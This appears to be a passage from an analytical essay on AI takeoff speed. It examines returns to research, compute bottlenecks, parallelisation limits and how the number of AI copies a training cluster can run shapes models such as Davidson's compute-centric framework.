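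The greater effect is on the value of extra copies. If experimental compute stays fixed, the exponent on labour falls from λ to λα. Davidson and Houlden's median for λ is 0.6, so with α at 0.5 the effective exponent is 0.3. Ten times more copies would then only double the speed of progress.

They use these values to estimate what would happen if an AI company replaced every researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Faster thinking avoids the penalty for parallel work, so it multiplies the speed by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together, they make progress about 15 times faster. If the company instead ran 900 copies per researcher at human speed, for the same total amount of thinking, progress would be only about 8 times faster (own arithmetic). Fewer, faster copies therefore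 produce more progress from the same amount of thinking, but they use chips less efficiently.

Other methods gave similar results. Five AI researchers who considered the same scenario gave answers that imply software progress would be about 10 times faster, and interviews about working with less compute led to an estimate of 21 times faster. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

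### Returns to research

With experimental compute held fixed, the condition for acceleration changes from λ/β > 1 to

r = λα ÷ β > 1

Researchers call r the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, so they can estimate r without knowing λ, α and β separately.

Davidson and Houlden start from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They then make five adjustments:

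- Better training also makes models more capable, which doubles the estimate to 2.8.
- Post-training improvements raise it to about 4.
- Past researchers had a growing supply of compute for experiments. Without that growth, the estimate falls to about 3.
- Some past discoveries were easy because bigger computers had just made them possible, which brings it down to 1.7.
- Returns will probably get worse as software approaches its limits, which leaves 1.2.

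They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. Without the first adjustment, the estimate would be about 0.85 even before the final deduction (own arithmetic), and progress would slow down. The evidence for that adjustment comes from toy machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on a newer analysis by Ho and Whitfill, which found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Some of these authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

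At Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the previous one. Software would have to double 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before the feedback doubled the speed of progress. Starting with ten times as many copies would double that speed from the first day (own arithmetic, with r held constant). The initial number of copies therefore matters a great deal if r is close to 1. At r = 3.6, each doubling takes 14% less time than the previous one, and the feedback doubles the speed of progress after fewer than five doublings.

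### Can researchers make up for missing experiments?

The formula for R assumes that there is always some amount of labour that can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whether this is true depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for an explosion in software quality while the amount of hardware stays the same. In the notation used here, they are:

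| Elasticity | What extra labour can do | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | Largely replace experimental compute | λ/β above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | Replace it with diminishing returns | λα/β above 1 |
| σ below 1 | Raise research speed only up to a ceiling | β below 0, so that ideas get *easier* to find |

The last condition would mean that progress accelerates even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so they think whether an explosion is possible depends mainly on σ.

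They estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should respond by using far more compute per employee. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips. This gave σ = 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily.

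But experiments may have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training run. If a company has a hundred times more compute but its largest run is also a hundred times bigger, it can run no more of these experiments than before. This version gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the result can't be distinguished from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

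Both estimates rest on weak data. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of how much compute each company used for experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The estimate of OpenAI's spending that Cunningham and colleagues cite would put experiment compute at nine times the compute for final runs. The size of this ratio wouldn't affect σ if it stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed.

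A further problem with the second estimate is that it uses training compute to help explain research compute, which is simply a third of training compute. This almost guaranteed a close fit, and with it much of the apparent need for more compute (own reasoning). Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate, 2.58, is also less secure than it looks. It stays above 1 in most of their checks but falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently, and any value below 1 implies a ceiling on research speed.

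### The dispute over the compute bottleneck

Erdil, who expects full automation of remote work to take about 20 years, doesn't think software alone will cause a sudden acceleration. He argues that researchers need experiments and data as well as ideas. Their jobs are also much messier than writing code and interpreting results, he says, so AI research may be no easier to automate than other remote work. He adds that many of the most important software advances work only at large scale. If so, more copies running on the same chips would soon run out of improvements that those chips could use. He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles.

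Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this limit with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. Once algorithms are good enough for the available compute, improving them further adds nothing until the company gets more chips. They cite a finding that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale.

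Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) answers an argument from Epoch AI based on American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If the elasticity were the same in AI research, and labour and compute had equal weight, unlimited researchers could speed up software progress by a factor of only about six. Other estimates from the wider economy imply maximum speed-ups of between 2 and about 100 times.

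Forethought considers a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. A great many skilled researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop failing ones early and make every piece of code more efficient. A washing machine factory has few comparable options. The economic estimates also come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automation could raise it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

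Forethought also notes that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible experiments near the largest scale has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were the limiting factor, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which only near-frontier experiments count. It is weaker evidence against Erdil's version, because the total compute available to researchers was growing throughout.

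Forethought concludes that the maximum speed is probably more than 30 times the current one, and gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Erdil gives a 10% chance to a smaller acceleration, so they still disagree, but less than their general positions suggest.

The next table shows what tenfold more copies would add under each view. The rows with a ceiling give labour and compute equal weight, as Forethought does, and apply no separate penalty for parallel work (own arithmetic).

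| Conversion | From today's research labour to 10 times as much | From 1,000 times to 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5, no ceiling | 3.2 times faster | 3.2 times faster |
| λ = 0.3, no ceiling | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling of 32 times today's speed | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Ceiling of 6 times | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Ceiling of 2 times | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The rows differ little for the first tenfold increase. They differ mainly when copies already outnumber human researchers by a large factor, as in the 2023 claim. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needed about as much compute to run as today's systems. Leading companies employ thousands. If both an early and a late takeoff begin with a workforce a thousand times larger than today's, and research speed has a low ceiling, the extra copies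 in the later takeoff add almost nothing to its speed.

### A limit on working in parallel

Adding copies might also stop speeding up research at some point, even when chips are plentiful. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects to the assumption that λ is constant, which implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in any amount of time. His counterexample is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over.

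AI research has similar sequences of steps. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily make each run shorter. The copies also need different ideas to work on. Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell therefore adds a second limit, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. If this technology improves as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual equation still works. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves even more slowly, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. He expects AI to be much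 easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share every result, but nobody has measured where the limit is.

### What companies reported in 2026

AI companies now use enough agents for the first rough comparisons with these models. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also says that the share of its research and development that AI did on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. These figures are all self-reported, and they measure how much the companies use AI rather than how much faster their models improve.

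If AI took over 26% of the work and people could spend all the time they saved on the rest, the same staff would get about 35% more done (own arithmetic). Tasks that AI can't do hold back the whole project. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by treating research tasks as complements, so speeding up one kind of task greatly has limited benefit if the others take as long as before. In that model, better AI gets more research out of each unit of compute and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Copies of today's models are limited in both respects. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

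Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out whether AI's contribution is already large enough for progress to accelerate without more researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, and multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so this is 1.
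2. The increase in research effort from one more ECI point, which is unknown.
3. The gain in capability from better software. Past models suggest about 6.5 ECI points each time software efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).

The product has to exceed 1, so one more ECI point must increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

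To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies from early 2025 didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff said that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold increase (own arithmetic). Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's answer was very likely too high. Faster engineering would also raise total research effort by less, since research needs compute too. When the evaluation organisation METR surveyed technical workers, it got answers between 1.4 and 2 times, or 2–4% per point.

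The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues took their figure of a threefold yearly improvement in software from a study of pre-training, but they also list a newer estimate of tenfold for all software progress. If research effort still triples every year, the tenfold estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, and even 9% would be enough for acceleration (own arithmetic). If research effort has grown faster than they assume, the threshold is higher. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that it has, but no company publishes how it divides its research spending between staff, experiments and agents.

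Their paper also offers another way to calculate the second quantity, by multiplying two numbers. One is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. The other is how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies, which older research on trading training for inference puts at 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point. For the product to reach 15%, a company would have to spend between half and practically all of its research budget on running AI (own arithmetic). They think agents' share of spending is still low.

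So AI's contribution was probably still below the threshold over this period, though not far below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect each ECI point to have a larger effect as AI takes over more tasks, and Chan and colleagues say that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Neither group has directly measured what an extra copy adds.

### How to test a conversion

Suppose a company runs ten times as many copies on AI research and measures only 10% faster software progress. The effective exponent on labour would then be about 0.04, instead of 0.3 or 0.5 (own arithmetic). The comparison would have to cover a short period, because over a longer one ideas also get harder to find, and the two effects are difficult to separate. It would also have to count only copies that can do the whole job, since results from adding agents to a mostly human team may be weak evidence about a fully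 automated one.

Trammell suggests giving the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to larger and larger groups of agents for the same length of time. If every tenfold increase in agents speeds up progress by the same factor, a constant λ is a fair description. If the gains shrink towards nothing, there is a ceiling on how much adding agents can speed up progress, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show whether it can be raised.

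A shortage of experiments could also cause a flat result. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers adds little but doubling both adds a lot, experiments are the bottleneck.

Testing r requires holding the supply of chips constant. Each doubling of software efficiency should then take less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Faster progress at a company that is also buying chips doesn't show that r is above 1, because the added chips could explain the speedup.

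Finally, progress has to be measured separately from activity. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability is falling no faster than before, the extra code hasn't sped up software progress.

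## Putting the asymmetry into a takeoff model

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses a very simple takeoff model, built to test whether spending more on training early would make takeoff slower. The author had expected that it would, but the model gave the opposite result.

The model treats spending, hardware and software as each having a limited amount of room for improvement, called an overhang. The calculation has five steps:

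1. Capability is the sum of three logarithms, those of investment (dollars spent on training), hardware efficiency (FLOP per dollar) and software efficiency (capability per FLOP). A tenfold gain in any of the three raises capability by 1.
2. Takeoff starts when capability reaches 36, the equivalent of a training run of 10^36 FLOP.
3. Until then, progress uses up about 3.7% of each remaining overhang per year. The investment overhang starts at four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000.
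4. Once takeoff starts, this rate becomes a hundred times higher, divided by a delay that differs between the overhangs. For investment, the delay is the time it takes to build a new supercomputer.
5. For software, the model also multiplies the rate by the fourth root of investment.

The fourth root is two square roots, the first for the even split between model size and data and the second for the penalty for working in parallel. Together they turn 10,000 times more investment into ten times as much research. The speed of takeoff is then the sum, over the three overhangs, of

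initial size × share remaining × rate of use

The author chose the rates so that takeoff would start around 2040, so the model doesn't predict that date. A further constant of 1/33 roughly cancels the fourth root in the standard scenario. The table shows how the maximum speed, in orders of magnitude per year, changes if companies use up the investment overhang three times faster before takeoff.

| Version of the model | Standard investment | Faster investment | Increase |
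|---|---|---|---|
| Without the asymmetry | 25.5 | 28 | 10% |
| With the asymmetry | 24 | 52 | 117% |

The 10% increase comes from the fixed threshold. If investment supplies more of the 36 points, hardware and software supply fewer, so more of their overhangs remain when AI takes over. Software has the largest overhang and the fastest rate of use, so whatever remains of its overhang has a large effect on speed.

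Removing that 10% from the second row leaves a factor of about 2, which is the fourth root of about 15. The model's settings make a 15-fold difference in investment plausible. If the calculation starts in 2023, the standard scenario uses up 47% of the investment overhang by 2040, and the faster one would have used up 15 times as much investment by about 2036 (own arithmetic). The asymmetry therefore accounts for nearly all of the doubling.

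The author calls these speeds "much more illustrative than predictive" and considers the relative increase more important. The speeds also reflect what the technology would allow, and one reply to the post notes that people who controlled development could choose to go orders of magnitude slower.

The result applies only if companies would otherwise still have room to raise spending when takeoff starts. If timelines are long enough for spending to reach its limit anyway, raising it early has no effect on takeoff speed, according to the post. Treating that limit as fixed is a simplification, because it grows with the supply of chips, as another reply points out.

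### Changing the fourth root

Both square roots are assumptions, and the earlier sections found a range of values for each. A more general version of the multiplier is

investment^(a × λ)

Here a is the exponent for how training data grows with training compute, and λ is the penalty for working in parallel. The post uses 0.5 for both. The table gives the multiplier for 100 times more investment (my calculation).

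| Growth of training data | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data has stopped growing (a = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kaplan's rule (a = 0.27) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Even split (a = 0.5) | 2.0 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Tokens per parameter rise tenfold (a = 0.75) | 2.8 | 5.6 | 32 |

The same substitution changes the post's main result of 52 orders of magnitude per year. With λ at 0.5, the result would be about 38 under Kaplan's rule, 73 if developers overtrained more and more, and 26 if data had stopped growing. With an even split and λ at 0.3, it would be about 40. These figures assume that the multiplier applies to the whole speed, which is close to true because software dominates it (own arithmetic). More investment speeds up takeoff in every case, but if data has stopped growing, the asymmetry adds nothing to the speedup.

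The post is inconsistent about diminishing returns. It lists as a possible failure that the model may overestimate the effect of the asymmetry because it assumes no decreasing returns to running more AI researchers. But the second square root is a decreasing return, and a footnote introduces it as one. With no decreasing returns, λ would be 1 and the faster scenario would reach about 100 orders of magnitude per year instead of 52 (own arithmetic). The warning makes sense only if it means that returns might decrease more steeply than a square root.

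### Other problems with the 2023 model

The multiplier should depend on training compute, which is investment times hardware efficiency, but the formula contains only investment. Leaving out efficiency exaggerates the effect of spending. In the faster scenario, takeoff starts with more investment but less efficient hardware, so training compute rises less than 15-fold. If hardware and software each made up half of the difference, training compute would rise about fourfold, and the maximum speed would be about 37 instead of 52 (own arithmetic).

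The model also has no feedback from better software to a larger workforce. The number of copies depends only on investment, so software progress slows as its overhang shrinks, unless investment rises fast enough to make up for it. Such a model can be used to compare starting speeds, but not to tell whether a small initial workforce would soon grow into a large one.

The most serious problem concerns the claim about short timelines. Takeoff always starts at 10^36, so the physical compute used in the training run is

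10^36 ÷ software efficiency

In this formula, training data, and with it the asymmetry, depends on how much software has improved by the start of takeoff, not on the date itself. Software ten times better would mean about a third as many copies on the training cluster (own arithmetic, with a = 0.5). In the post's one comparison, the earlier takeoff has the larger asymmetry, because extra spending brought that takeoff forward.

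A short timeline with a small asymmetry would require a lower threshold, which the post's model keeps at 36. Lowering it to 34 with the same software would cut training compute by a factor of 100 and divide the multiplier by 3.2 (own arithmetic). It would also leave more of the overhangs unused at the start of takeoff, which by the post's reasoning makes takeoff faster. The remark that shorter timelines have slower takeoffs leaves out this second effect.

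### Davidson's compute-centric model

The post's author also tried the idea in a much larger model, which Davidson (2023) describes in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. It uses the same three quantities, but multiplies them instead of adding their logarithms:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the computation a training run would have needed with 2020 algorithms. In Davidson's central scenario, AI trained with 10^32 effective FLOP can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI trained with 10^36 can perform all of them. He calls this difference of four orders of magnitude the effective FLOP gap. Takeoff is complete once AI has crossed the gap and there are enough chips to replace everyone doing the tasks.

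The size of the gap is mostly a guess. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson thought two more jumps of that size might be enough, which would make the gap about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability in humans and animals suggested about two orders of magnitude. He considered anything from one to eight plausible.

Once he had chosen a gap, he estimated how long it would take to cross:

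| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Four orders of magnitude at 0.5 per year, without help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model, without help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI automating research and other work | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions | 3 years |

In each time step, the full model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can do. It then calculates how much AI and people together improve software, hardware and the wider economy, which determines the size of the next training run. The simulations give a median of about 3 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median is shorter than in the central scenario partly because the simulations allow for smaller gaps and for AI research being easier to automate than other work. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical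 summary, gives a median of 3.6 years.

### Counting AIs in Davidson's model

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates the number of AIs by dividing the available computing capacity by the capacity needed to run one AI. He assumes that an AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10^36 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP per second to run, both with 2020 algorithms. Under some further assumptions, the world could run about 10 trillion of these AIs by the time a developer had trained the first.

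The ratio of the two numbers is 10^20 seconds. With T for the training time in seconds and f for the share of the world's chips used in the training run, the number of AIs that all the chips could run at that moment is

10^20 ÷ (T × f)

If training took 100 days and used every chip, this would be about 12 trillion (own arithmetic). The asymmetry is thus an assumption of the model. Better software reduces the compute needed for training and for running AIs by the same factor, so it cancels out. Chip prices and total spending also cancel out. Spending on the training run matters only if it changes f. If a developer uses a larger share of the world's chips to reach the threshold sooner, the world has fewer chips in total at that point and can run fewer AIs.

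This affects the test in *An illustrative model*, which used the interactive version of Davidson's model from Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The test raised two settings together: how fast the share of world output spent on AI compute grows before people recognise AI's economic potential, and how fast it grows afterwards. The author expected higher values to speed up takeoff because more of the hardware and software overhangs would remain and the asymmetry would be larger. The maximum speed changed in the expected direction. The author concluded that the two models plausibly agree, but warned that this was far from enough to show the simpler one was right.

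But only the first reason can apply. Davidson's ratio of training to running costs stays the same no matter how fast spending grows, so the result can't support the claimed effect of training data (own reasoning). Faster spending growth also speeds up takeoff directly, since it is one of the three ways to increase effective compute.

The fixed ratio also makes the number of AIs very large. At about five tokens per second, roughly human reading speed, 10^20 seconds comes to 5 × 10^20 tokens. By the 3D formula, the training data would have to be about 170 million trillion tokens. That is over 100,000 times the highest ceiling considered earlier, which was 1,200 trillion tokens with repeated text. A cluster that trained a model on 1,200 trillion tokens in 100 days could run about 80 million copies at five tokens per second, rather than trillions (own arithmetic).

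One reason for the difference is that better sample efficiency reduces the compute needed for training but not the compute needed to run each copy. Davidson's model has no data term to capture this. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list the omission of data and training environments first among the model's limitations. He thought takeoff could be slower or faster than the model predicts, depending on how quickly developers could get more data.

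### How much the number of AIs matters there

Even a very large correction to the number of AIs might change Davidson's results little. If AI can do half of all research tasks, people concentrate on the other half, and total output at least doubles. Even with unlimited AIs doing their half, output would rise only about eightfold, because the human tasks would limit the total. If AIs already produced a thousand times as much per task as people, running ten times as many of them would raise total output by only 4% (own arithmetic using Davidson's formula).

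Fully automated research no longer has to wait for humans, but it still needs equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AIs with no additional equipment could make hardware research about 100 times faster. Compute for experiments limits software research. He found that a lack of chips for running AIs rarely held back automation. His list of the seven most important parameters has the penalty for parallel research in third place and doesn't include the compute needed to run an AI.

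The exception is when powerful AI takes unexpectedly little compute to train. Davidson warns that if training takes less than 10^28 FLOP, there may be too few AIs to speed up research significantly. If each copy uses 10^16 FLOP per second, 10^28 FLOP would run about 32,000 copies for a year (own arithmetic), comparable to the tens of thousands of people he thought were working on AI software. In this case, the number of copies could limit the start of takeoff, as the 2023 claim requires.

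Over most of the range, though, lower training requirements make takeoff faster in his model. When he reduced the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median length of takeoff fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years. In his forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he put the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at about 25% with the higher requirement and 40% with the lower one. If AI is easy to train, the gap between partial and full automation can't be very wide. Developers would also start crossing that gap while using only a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of it by using more of them.

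The 2023 claim is about the period after full automation. Davidson expected AI to go from that point to being far better than any human in less than a year, mainly because a huge number of AIs would be available to work on software.

### Using copies to finish sooner

A developer with enough compute to run trillions of AIs could train a weaker model and let it think for longer, instead of waiting for one good enough to do every task. In Davidson's example, a training run of 10^34 FLOP falls short of the requirement by a factor of 100. The developer runs the resulting model on enough compute for 100 billion full-strength AIs, and gets the work of perhaps one billion of them. He thought this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and it brought his central date forward by about five years.

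*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* notes that this exchange was switched off in the version under review. The reviewer thought it should be on, because the results were very sensitive to it and developers would almost certainly make the trade. The reviewer's analysis put the limit at about three orders of magnitude. If developers make this trade, the asymmetry affects when takeoff begins as well as how fast it goes. A larger asymmetry gives them more spare compute to trade for an earlier start, but trading it leaves less for running extra copies (own reasoning).

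The same reviewer objected to the assumption, which the 2023 post also makes, that a software improvement is equally valuable at every scale. When researchers replaced an older design for language models with the transformer, the saving in compute grew with the size of the training run. If that trend held from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, the saving would be about 150 times larger than under a constant multiplier. Investment would then make better software more valuable as well as substitute for it, so simply adding logarithms, as the post does, would no longer work.

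The reviewer thought new tricks such as chain of thought might bring full automation much sooner than the model predicts. But if the model's general approach was right, the reviewer thought takeoff could be slower than Davidson estimated, because much of his evidence sets only a lower limit on the gap.

### Copies in newer models

Later models have mostly changed how AI research turns into progress, not how training data affects the number of copies. In Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model, published by Forethought, the number of copies grows with software efficiency, but training data is not a separate variable in the research formula. A software improvement that reduces the data needed for training therefore has the same effect in the model as one that reduces the compute needed to run each copy.

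According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Epoch AI's GATE model uses the same basic method as Davidson's 2023 model. GATE estimates training requirements from the human brain and divides AI research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. It represents the copies as "automation compute", the computing power that does the automated tasks, alongside compute for experiments. With its median settings, GATE predicts that AI will be able to do all cognitive work in 2034. Davidson's model originally gave 2040, but newer data on compute and algorithms move its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

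The AI Futures Model itself gives less weight to the number of copies. It divides the path to superintelligence into three stages:

- AI automates all of a company's coding, which lets the company carry out experiments faster.
- AI learns research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher.
- AI does all the research and improves itself, until progress approaches the limits of intelligence.

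More coding labour helps less and less as experiments become the bottleneck. In the fastest takeoffs, improvements in research taste (skill at choosing what to test) are usually enough on their own to make each doubling of capability quicker than the last. In such a model, running ten times as many copies of an AI with the same taste would help much less than modestly improving what each copy chooses to test.

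With one author's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year. The author raises this to 30%, partly because a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. That would make extra copies of the AI more valuable than the model assumes.

Training data enters the AI Futures Model only through the assumption that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. The same author suspects that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a little. In the model, data helps make AI more capable, but it doesn't determine how many copies the training cluster can run.

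An even simpler approach appears in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). With L for human research labour and f for the share of research that AI has automated, the effective labour is

L ÷ (1 − f)

At 50% automation, the researchers get twice as much done, and at 99%, a hundred times as much. The formula doesn't include the number of AI copies doing the automated part, so two companies with the same f get the same boost even if one can run ten times as many AIs. This matches the lower limit in Davidson's model, where AIs do no more per task than people.

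Testing the 2023 claim in any of these models would require changing how they count AIs. Davidson's model, for example, would have to replace its fixed 10^20 seconds with a quantity that grows with physical training compute, with an exponent of about 0.5 if developers split extra compute evenly between parameters and data. Software progress would need two parts, one that reduces the text a model must learn from and one that reduces the compute per token. A simulation could then compare takeoffs with the same chip stock and different amounts of training data, which the existing versions can't do (own reasoning).

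## Comparing short and long timelines

If powerful AI arrives early, the size of the training/inference asymmetry depends on why. It will be smaller if AI needs less compute than expected, and larger if companies sped up development by spending more on training.

The 2023 claim is about discovering that timelines are short, not about making them short. People can discover that AI requires little compute but can't make it so, whereas they can choose a bigger training budget. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* adds in its last footnote that hurrying would slow takeoff only if it used up relatively more of the possible software improvements without increasing the asymmetry.

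### Four reasons for an earlier or later takeoff

In the reference case below, takeoff comes in four years. Training compute grows fivefold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2020. Software efficiency triples every year, the figure Cunningham and colleagues used. The world's chip stock also triples every year, as it did in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). After four years, training compute and software together have improved about 50,000-fold, the amount takeoff requires.

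The other cases each change one thing:

- **Low requirement:** takeoff needs 100 times less effective compute.
- **Faster spending:** training compute grows tenfold a year instead of fivefold.
- **Faster software:** software efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold.
- **Pause:** after three years, developers stop all large training runs for two years while factories keep making chips. Software research either continues or stops too.

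The table gives each result as a multiple of the reference case. It assumes that training always takes the same time, that data grows with the square root of training compute, and that the best possible software is the same in every case (own arithmetic).

| Case | Years until takeoff | Training compute | Training data and asymmetry | Software improvement still unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
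| Low requirement | 2.3 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| Faster spending | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Faster software | 3.2 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Pause, software research continues | 5 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Pause, software research stops | 5 | 3 | 1.7 | 3 |

A low requirement has two opposing effects on takeoff speed. The training cluster can run only a quarter as many copies, but those copies have 6.5 times more software improvement left to find. In the 2023 model, speed depends on the remaining orders of magnitude of software improvement and on the square root of the number of copies. Having a quarter of the copies halves the speed, while the factor of 6.5 adds only 0.8 orders of magnitude. Takeoff is therefore slower than in the reference case, unless the reference case had less than about 0.8 orders of magnitude left (own arithmetic). This supports the 2023 claim given its own assumptions,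 but the one about the best possible software could be wrong. AI might need little compute because existing methods are already close to the best ones, or because far better methods exist than anyone expected.

In the 2023 model, faster spending speeds up takeoff because it increases both the number of copies and the room for software improvement. Faster software progress reduces both. It is the only way of shortening timelines that meets the footnote's conditions, so the author suggested that work on software efficiency could be beneficial overall. The author also thought a strong open-source community might slow takeoff, because most of its researchers can't afford huge clusters and would work on software.

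That suggestion works only if the extra progress comes from extra effort. If software is improving quickly because ideas are easier to find than people thought, AI researchers will find them easily too. So it again matters whether someone causes the faster progress or merely learns of it.

The effect of a pause on the asymmetry depends on whether software research stops. *An illustrative model* expects a pause mainly to slow software progress, and so treats it as similar to higher spending. In the table, the two are similar if software research stops. If it continues, developers need a smaller training run after the pause, and the asymmetry is smaller than it would have been without the pause.

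### Counting all the chips

So far, the asymmetry covers only the copies that the training cluster can run. A developer whose AI could do research would want to run it on other chips too. Let φ be the training cluster's share of the world's chip stock. If every chip ran the model, the number of copies would be

3D ÷ (φ × T × s)

with D for training tokens, T for training time and s for the speed of each copy, as before.

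Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 trillion tokens in 100 days, using 2% of the world's chips. At 50 tokens per second per copy, the training cluster could then run about 700,000 copies of the model, and all the world's chips could run about 35 million. Now suppose 1% of the training compute had been enough, with the same number of chips in the world. If the reduction were split evenly between data and model size, the model would train on 10 trillion tokens. The asymmetry would be ten times smaller, because the cluster could run only 70,000 copies. But the cluster's share of the world's chips (φ) would be just 0.02%, so the potential workforce across all chips would be ten times larger, at 350 million copies (own arithmetic).

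This happens because the model is also ten times smaller, so each copy needs a tenth of the compute. The formula shows it more directly after a substitution. If the whole stock performs K FLOP per second, the training cluster performs φK, and training takes φKT = 6ND. Putting this into the formula gives

copies on all chips = K ÷ (2 × N × s)

Once a model can run on every chip, training data affects the number of copies only by changing how large the model is.

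Lukas Finnveden argued in qualitative terms in 2023, in the post where he estimated that the world could run about 500,000 copies, that a smaller training run means fewer copies on the training cluster but leaves more of the world's compute free to run others. A developer could buy that compute or sell the software to its owners, or a government could seize the software.

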